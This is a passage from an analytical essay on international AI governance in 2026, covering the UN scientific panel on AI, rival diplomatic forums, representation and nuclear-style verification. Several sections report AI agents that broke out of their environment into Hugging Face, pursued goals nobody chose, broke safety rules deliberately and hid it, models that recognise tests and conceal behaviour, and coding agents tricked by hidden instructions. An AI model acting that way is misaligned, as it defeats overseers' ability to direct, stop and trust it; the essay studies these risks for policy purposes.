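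Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that developing countries wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed giving governments any channel for influence. The richer countries largely prevailed, and no government reviews the Panel's drafts or approves their wording.

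The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that the secretary-general, António Guterres, chose 40 of more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

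The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States demanded one on the appointment of the members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building in poorer countries as a core issue. Britain asked the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.

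The American delegation also said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The Panel has no authority over anyone, so the United States would give up no control by accepting its findings. The delegation's complaint that the selection was "non-transparent" is fairer, because the Assembly required the criteria for the open call to be published, but not the reasons for choosing one candidate over another. The vote also shows that a government may resist even shared findings if it suspects that rules will follow.

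### What the Panel found in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven domains, and the table gives one finding from each.

| Domain | A finding |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Capabilities are improving faster than methods of testing them |
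| Science, health, education and farming | AI has screened over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, alongside an existing care network |
| Economy | Young American workers in exposed jobs saw employment fall by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
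| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from persuasive models worked as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
| Management and governance | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, and few measure whether they work |

The Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't.

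The benefits it describes usually come with conditions. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutor that gave only guided hints raised them by 127%. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI.

The Panel's admissions of ignorance may be as useful to a minister as its findings. It cannot say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, how much AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, or which governance instruments work. It is less clear about how confident it is in its other claims. IPCC reports use a fixed scale, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The Panel's report has no such scale, so readers cannot easily tell a well-established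 result from a single striking study.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

The Panel's central problem is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this "evidence dilemma". Evidence can take a long time to become clear, as it did in climate science. The IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001 that humans had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. It did not call human influence unequivocal until 2021.

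Whether officials should wait for more evidence depends on how likely it is to arrive before the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new type of agent is dangerous. Restricting it would cause a loss of 5 units, and a disaster would cause a loss of 100. If there is an 80% chance that research would reveal any danger in time to restrict the agent, the average loss from waiting is 2.4, which is better than losing 5 by restricting it now. If the chance of a timely warning is only 40%, the average loss from waiting is 6.2, and officials should restrict the agent at once. The two options are equal when that chance is about 53%.

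AI models that recognise tests and hide what they do make a timely warning less likely, but governments can raise the chance of one by making incident reporting compulsory. If reporting cost 1 unit and raised that chance from 40% to 80%, the expected cost of reporting and waiting together would be 3.4 units, less than that of either restricting the agent now or waiting without reports.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole over Antarctica. The signatories agreed to cut the main CFCs by half and to have experts reassess the science at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. An early AI rule could likewise state which findings would lead governments to tighten or relax it, so that accepting the rule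 would not commit them permanently on weak evidence.

### The September brief on AI agents

Two weeks after the July report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents. The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, was about the incident. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows the system to do so. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

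The Panel's immediate explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried by a second explanation, that current training methods can produce agents with goals nobody chose for them, which then break safety rules on purpose and hide it. Better security would help with the first problem, but an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat its uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

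In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They argue that the brief emphasises an abstract risk at the expense of corporate liability, which lawyers already know how to apply. They also question why the Panel chose this incident and criticise the Panel as opaque.

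The criticism is partly right. OpenAI built the environment that let its agents out, and a reader who remembers only the misaligned goals could forget that. But both explanations can be true. A zoo is liable if it leaves a cage open, and it still helps to know whether the cage held a rabbit or a tiger. If agents do acquire goals that nobody gave them, a company with much better security may later face the same problem, and a court would need to know that to judge how much care was reasonable.

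### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, an international assessment of AI, predates the UN's Panel. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes it, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Bengio is again the chair. In the latest edition, Bengio (2026) lists an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The advisers give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any policy.

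| | Climate panel | UN's AI Panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Member governments | UN General Assembly | Governments at a 2023 summit |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | Hundreds, chosen afresh for each cycle | 40 members | A chair and more than 100 experts |
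| What governments do | Review drafts and approve the summary | Appoint the members | Nominate technical advisers |
| Main report | Every six or seven years | Every year | About every year |
| Between reports | Special reports | Thematic briefs | Key updates |

The *International AI Safety Report* can go deeper into the dangers of frontier models because it leaves out farming, languages and most of the other subjects the Panel covers. The Panel has a mandate from a body in which every state has a vote, which matters to governments that were not invited to the early summits. Agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, because the same person chairs both and the Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main claims about safety, including the evidence dilemma.

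### Expertise, speed and access

American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, but only four of the Panel's 40 members come from the United States and China. A panel chosen only for experience in training frontier models would have a very different membership, including many people who work for the companies under assessment. Oweke points out that four members already hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, and he doubts that the Panel can stay free of the industry's influence.

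Geographical balance adds expertise on some questions. The Panel notes, for example, that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, so safeguards designed elsewhere may miss it. Balance helps much less with questions such as whether a new training method makes models deceptive. Members can consult outside experts informally, and will need to, because 40 people across seven domains is an average of fewer than six per domain.

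Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Such ties would give governments an easy reason to ignore findings they dislike, even though the ties would not show that any finding is wrong. The Panel therefore has a strong interest in publishing its members' disclosures in full.

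Critics also question whether annual reports can keep up with AI. The Panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports and, even at the slower rate, more than a thousandfold over a six-year climate assessment cycle. The Panel publishes thematic briefs to address this problem. The first came out 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which is quick for the UN. But Oweke warns that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". Speed matters most for numbers, which go out of date quickly, while a finding that agents can conceal their actions will probably stay valid for longer.

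Access to evidence is a harder problem. The Panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. A panel that synthesises existing research has the same gaps as that research. If a developer runs twenty tests and publishes only the fifteen that went well, forty careful scientists could read every published result and still conclude that the model is safer than it is. Outsiders can test released models themselves, but unreleased models are often more capable. Even METR's weeks inside Anthropic would help the Panel only partly, because of the redactions.

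The General Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand data. The IPCC has no such power either, but it can manage because climate scientists publish most of what it needs. Giving the Panel this power would probably turn its scientists into inspectors, and states would then want to control who they were and what they wrote. The United States voted against the Panel even without it. National regulators are better placed to compel disclosure, and they could pass combined results to the Panel without naming companies. In the meantime, the Panel could, without any new authority, publish what it asked each developer for and what it received.

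### Whether assessments change policy

The best evidence that scientific assessments can change decisions comes from ozone. In March 1988 a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning well beyond Antarctica. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont was already working on substitutes, so the science was not its only reason, but the company had been resisting a phase-out earlier that month.

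The record on climate is more mixed. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990 and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later, though they might have done so anyway. The IPCC's influence is clearer in Britain. After its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019 Parliament committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050. Yet the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report at the 2018 UN climate conference, two months after governments had approved its summary line by line. Countries took much longer to agree on who should bear the cost than on the science, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

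It is too early to tell for AI. The July report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting, but the co-chairs' summary noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days after the September brief, Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The speech shows his reach as the Panel's co-chair more than the influence of the Panel's findings. His call for licensing may also make it hard for governments that oppose it to see him as a neutral assessor.

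An assessment can also change what governments are responsible for, even if they ignore it. The duty of due diligence covers only foreseeable dangers, and once a panel appointed by the General Assembly has published a warning, governments will find it much harder to claim they did not know about the danger. Guterres made the same point when he launched the July report: "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

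## Forums where states could agree on rules

Governments that accept a scientific warning still need somewhere to negotiate a response. Several forums already exist, and they differ mainly in who takes part. A universal body gives every state a voice, while a small group includes only the states whose agreement would change what frontier developers do.

### Every state, or the few that matter most

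According to the UN panel's figures, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, but the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people. An agreement among the other 191 members of the United Nations would cover most of the world's people but only about 10% of that computing power.

Small groups also agree more quickly when every member has a veto, as is usual in diplomacy. If each government has an independent 97% chance of accepting a clause, the chance that all accept it is 94% for two governments, about 53% for the 21 members of the G20 (19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union) and 0.3% for the whole United Nations. Real governments bargain and follow one another, so the true odds are better, but negotiators often get everyone's consent by weakening the text.

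When states decide by majority vote, no single state can block the decision. The UN General Assembly was able to appoint its AI panel even though the United States voted against it. A majority could adopt a rule in the same way, but it couldn't make the American government apply the rule in California.

The advantage of a universal body is legitimacy, meaning that people accept its decisions as rightful even when those decisions go against them. Legitimacy makes limits harder to escape, because a developer trying to avoid one needs a country to host its data centre, and a government that had no say in the limit has less reason to turn the developer away.

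Negotiators can use both designs in turn. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other states then bargained for promises on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament, and in June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to four. The two superpowers could draft quickly because they already agreed on the main point, and working through the UN brought in more states than they could easily have recruited alone. But states that join late can only amend a text that others have written. Many non-nuclear states still complain that the nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm.

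### One institution or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) whether AI needs one main international institution. A central body has more political weight, and governments with few diplomats can follow one negotiation more easily than several. It can also discourage forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever body will give it the answer it wants.

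However, large institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few states will accept and weak rules that many will. Separate bodies can experiment, and if one fails, the others can continue. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many small ones, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being.

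Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an inventory of more than a hundred bodies involved in governing AI. Having so many does little harm when they do research or training, because a second course for regulators doesn't undo the first. But competing forums can undermine a limit on capability. If one forum set the limit at 175 on a capability index and another set it at 185, developers would want to operate under the higher limit, and governments that wanted their business would have a reason to join that forum.

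### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the scientific panel. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as the first forum on AI in which every country has a seat. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, attended by delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 30 member states therefore sent no delegation.

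The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Its main output is a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who could record where views converged without every state's approval of the wording. They reported calls to narrow the gaps between countries, protect human rights and children, and help developing countries shape AI as well as use it. They also found that governments still disagreed about what kind of institution should follow.

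The United States took part at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House science adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's delegate asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice makes sense for a country with no frontier developer, which can do little alone to make frontier models safer but could use trained engineers next year. The choice also suggests a possible bargain, like the one in the ozone treaty, in which poorer states accept safety rules and richer states pay for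 the means to carry them out.

The Dialogue may not last long enough to arrange one, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which some participants called the Geneva session the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others thought the talk had stayed too abstract.

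### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is setting up its own permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in the city a year later.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other bodies and agreements. They rated how strongly each founding text emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined the ratings as

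orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also gave a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Five of the 15 cases show the range:

| Body or agreement | Who can join | Orientation | Formal structure, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any sovereign state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0 | 3 |
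| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | One region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established body both opens membership to every state, regardless of political values, and puts development first. WAICO would therefore suit governments that want help with AI but don't want scrutiny of their human rights record.

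The index is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and look as if it favoured development over rights. The comparison is also between a proposal and negotiated laws, which are usually more specific. It excludes the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with near-universal membership that works on the digital divide, as a technical body. But the low score for formal structure doesn't depend on the index. When Guey and colleagues wrote in June, nobody outside the project knew who would pay for WAICO or how it would take decisions. The July agreement should have settled some of this.

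WAICO is a poor candidate for negotiating limits on frontier models. Its stated purpose is to spread AI, and because any government can join without conditions, it has little leverage over its members. It could still matter for safety, because China's action plan for AI governance includes safety and controllability among its principles, and members could ask China, as host, what its developers do to follow them.

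The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition launched in December 2025 that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. Also in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. China is organising one group around development and the United States another around supply chains, so a government can now be active in AI diplomacy without discussing limits.

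### The AI summits and the safety institutes

The first global summit on AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Later summits focused less on safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, but China signed it. The declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 contained only voluntary commitments, and both the United States and China endorsed it.

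A government's signature on a summit declaration is weak evidence of what it would give up. The summits' more lasting product is a group of national institutes that test AI models. Ten of them, counting the European Union's, formed an international network in November 2024. The founding members included the United States but not China.

The network has no authority over developers, but its members can do technical work that diplomats can't. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries then asked what they could learn from the institute, and that Britain wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada on a technology that the United States and China dominate. In October the institute's *Towards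 technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans for technical standards. The institute wants to agree good practice with developers first, which could later inform formal standards, and it isn't trying to make anything compulsory.

Developing tests before rules is sensible, since governments cannot enforce a testing rule until they have a test they all trust. China's absence weakens this effort. In July a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating models. If two groups of testers develop different methods, governments could have a reason to dismiss each other's results when they most need to agree on them.

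### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in December 2026 and holds it through 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs what he wanted to broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls it the Manchester Compact and gives four guardrails:

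1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham acted on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. He read parts of it aloud in an exchange that Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham added that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

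The second and third guardrails are the easiest to turn into rules. A treaty or a national law can set a deadline for reporting incidents, and leading American companies already let outsiders test some of their models. The practical argument will be about how much testers can publish. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, raised this at once, pointing out that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

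The first guardrail's requirements are much less clear. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If the guardrail means that developers must prove their next model controllable before training it, frontier development would have to stop. If it means only that they should try, every developer could say it already complies. Someone will have to choose a standard between the two, and the four sentences don't indicate where it should be.

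The fourth guardrail could be a problem for China. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses them, and many leading Chinese models are available to download. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, told G20 ministers in September that openness was part of AI's nature and a way to narrow the gap between countries. He also wanted international standards to be set mainly through the UN, and a G20 compact would be made outside it.

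The US government objects more to new institutions than to any one guardrail. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reported that the American hosts would press the G20 innovation ministers not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. The hosts got part of what they wanted. In a statement agreed by consensus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but they allowed for international discussions and did not rule out new bodies. They did not mention loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

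That omission seems to count against the argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., March 2026) that a crisis could lead to global coordination. The summer's incidents seem to have helped change Burnham's mind, but they had no visible effect on the text that all the G20's members could accept. Perhaps the crisis was too small, or perhaps trade and innovation ministers were the wrong people to respond to it.

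A modest compact could fit the sentence on sovereignty. Each government would write incident reporting and outside testing into its own law, and Britain's institute would offer its methods, without the need for an international regulator. The G20 cannot compel its members in any case. Trump has called existential warnings about AI a hoax, but he has also spoken of guardrails, as Burnham was careful to mention. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to take part. A compact without them could still improve reporting in Britain or Canada, but it would leave out nearly all the companies whose incidents matter most.

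### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

A short bilateral agreement between the United States and China could do more than a declaration by a hundred states, because each government can bind its own developers. The incident channel and dialogue they agreed on in September could be useful in a crisis, but they place no requirements on a company about to train a new model.

Other states could gain or lose from these talks. They would benefit if the two powers raced less, and might not care who wrote the agreement. But two governments negotiating alone could agree to slow their rivals more than themselves, for example by restricting everybody else's access to chips in the name of safety. The table compares the talks with the larger forums.

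| Forum | Members | Powers | Output so far | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion only | Co-chairs' summary | Took part at working level | Backs the UN as the main channel for standards |
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories | Still taking shape | Founding agreement | Leads its own coalition | Founder and host |
| AI summits | Varies | None; voluntary pledges | Declarations and company promises | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
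| Institute network | 10 at its founding | None over developers | Shared work on testing | Founding member | Outside at its founding |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | None of its own | Four proposed guardrails | Opposes new bodies | Prefers the UN for standards |
| US–China talks | 2 | Each can bind its own companies | Agreed channel and dialogue | Takes part | Takes part |

### Who may speak for humanity

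None of these forums can claim to represent everyone, though politicians at all of them talk about humanity. A common test for such a claim is the all-affected principle, which the American political scientist Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Under this principle, anyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in making them. On this view, a nurse in Malawi has some claim to a say in how OpenAI trains its models, since an accident with one of them could shut down her hospital.

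In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. He argued that the only consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving almost everyone on Earth a vote on almost everything. This would be absurd for a town's parking rules, but a technology that might cause a global catastrophe really could affect almost everyone.

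Rules do not affect everyone equally. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to what each person has at stake. Suppose a rule closing a region's data centres would harm each of its 10 million people by 50 units and benefit each of 90 million people elsewhere by 1 unit. The rule would pass easily if everyone had an equal vote, but it would fail by 500 million to 90 million if votes were weighted by stakes.

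Now suppose the rule would also remove a 1% chance of a disaster in which all 100 million people would lose 1,000 units each. Removing that risk is worth an expected 10 units to each person. The region's people now lose 40 units each and the others gain 11, so if votes are weighted by stakes, the rule passes by 990 million to 400 million. Stakes are a fair basis for weighting votes, but here they depend on the size of the risk, which the voters disagree about. This is less of a problem for the very worst outcomes, because if a disaster could kill everyone, everyone has a life at stake and equal votes look about right.

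Giving each state one vote represents the world's people only roughly. The 129 least populous members of the United Nations form a two-thirds majority but contain less than a tenth of the world's population. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has no seat. Many governments are not accountable to their citizens. The submissions to the Geneva Dialogue suggest that even accountable governments may have different priorities from other groups, although the people who send submissions to the UN are not typical of the public either.

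One option is to choose participants by lot. A Global Assembly of 100 randomly selected people discussed climate change in 2021, before that year's UN climate conference. If organisers drew 1,000 people from the whole world to discuss AI, about 790 would live outside the United States and China. Such an assembly could say with some authority what people think after hearing the evidence. It would have no power over developers, and whoever chose the experts would have considerable influence over its conclusions.

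Future generations have no vote in any of these schemes, though a permanent mistake would harm them most. Wales has a commissioner who reviews public decisions on their behalf and can advise but not veto. A commissioner for AI would have to guess what future people want, and supporters and opponents of a slowdown disagree about that. Supporters say future people would want to inherit a world still under human control, while opponents say they would want the cures that faster progress could bring.

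A decision also needs a stronger mandate if later generations could not reverse it. A body or company that builds superintelligence may settle the matter for everyone, while a delay leaves the choice to people who could not be consulted. A fairly unrepresentative group of governments could therefore justify agreeing to wait, but no existing group could justify agreeing to go ahead on humanity's behalf. The argument is weaker for people who are ill today, because they could die waiting for treatments that a delay postpones. They have a claim to be heard about how long any delay should last.

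### Whether a body strong enough would be dangerous

A representative body that could stop any developer anywhere would have to know where the world's chips were and be able to override governments that hid them. Whoever captured it could use the same powers to spy on opponents or keep advanced AI for themselves. Immanuel Kant expressed a similar fear in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, which he thought would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

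States have rejected strong international control partly because they expected other states to dominate it. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. The present American government objected to the UN's AI panel for a similar reason.

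One reply to the worry that an international body could become tyrannical is that power over AI is already concentrated. Almost none of the people affected can vote for the executives who decide what to train or for the governments that oversee them. A world in which no one had such power would be safer than one with an international body, but it isn't an option. This reply shows that doing nothing also risks tyranny, but not that a global body would carry a smaller risk.

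An international body need not have a government's full powers to control AI. It could count chips and inspect large data centres without owning an army, raising taxes or training its own models. Its designers could also separate inspection from enforcement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a board of member states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, so the people who find a breach do not decide the punishment. However, dividing the work this way slows action, and any permanent member of the Security Council, including both leading AI powers, can block the final step.

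A time limit would also help. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade, and that a strong body would cut it to 2% but have a 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in each decade it exists. Over ten years, the body would lower the total risk from 5% to about 3%. Over a century, its chance of falling into the wrong hands would reach almost 10%. Such a body may therefore be worth having for a decade but not for a century, which is a reason to make it expire unless its members vote to renew it.

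As developers learn to train powerful models with less compute, inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres would have to watch smaller ones, and eventually machines that universities and ordinary businesses own. An inspection body with narrow powers in its first year could need very broad ones by its tenth, and might find it hard to give them up. Its founders would do better to decide in advance how small a facility it may inspect, even though some dangerous projects could then escape inspection.

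## Enforced limits and how they could be checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. A limit on AI that rested on promises would be at least as easy to break, because a training run leaves less physical evidence than a weapons factory.

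### What verification has to deliver

Verification means that outsiders check whether a party is doing what it promised, and it can help without being perfect. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer slows down if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Suppose it puts the chance at 60%, and inspectors then visit the rival and find nothing. If they would have caught a cheat half the time, the clean result raises the estimate to 75%, and the developer slows down. Inspectors who would catch a cheat slightly more than a quarter of the time would also be good enough. But a developer that starts at 30% needs inspectors who would catch a cheat about four times in five. Governments that deeply distrust each other, as the American and Chinese ones do, therefore need much more intrusive checks.

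The checks must also detect violations early enough for governments to respond. If a secret project needs eight months to gain a lead that nobody can close, and other governments need three months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have five months to find the project.

Inspectors must do all this without spreading secrets. An inspector who learned how a developer trains its best model could pass the method to a rival, and the inspection would speed up the race. Arms control offers some precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories.

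### The nuclear bargain and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. The other parties promised to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

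*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946 because it feared American dominance, and China could reject an AI agreement for the same reason.

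The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear states' side of the bargain. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60, ships 55 and ends with 103, then 2 kg are missing. The agency treats 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, roughly the time a state would need to make a weapon from it. But measurements are never exact, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten possible bombs.

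The agency therefore also watches the material. It monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which models an AI treaty on the nuclear regime.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq did join, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites without noticing the secret weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Largely in response, stronger inspection powers were introduced in 1997. They let inspectors look for undeclared material, but only in states that accept them.

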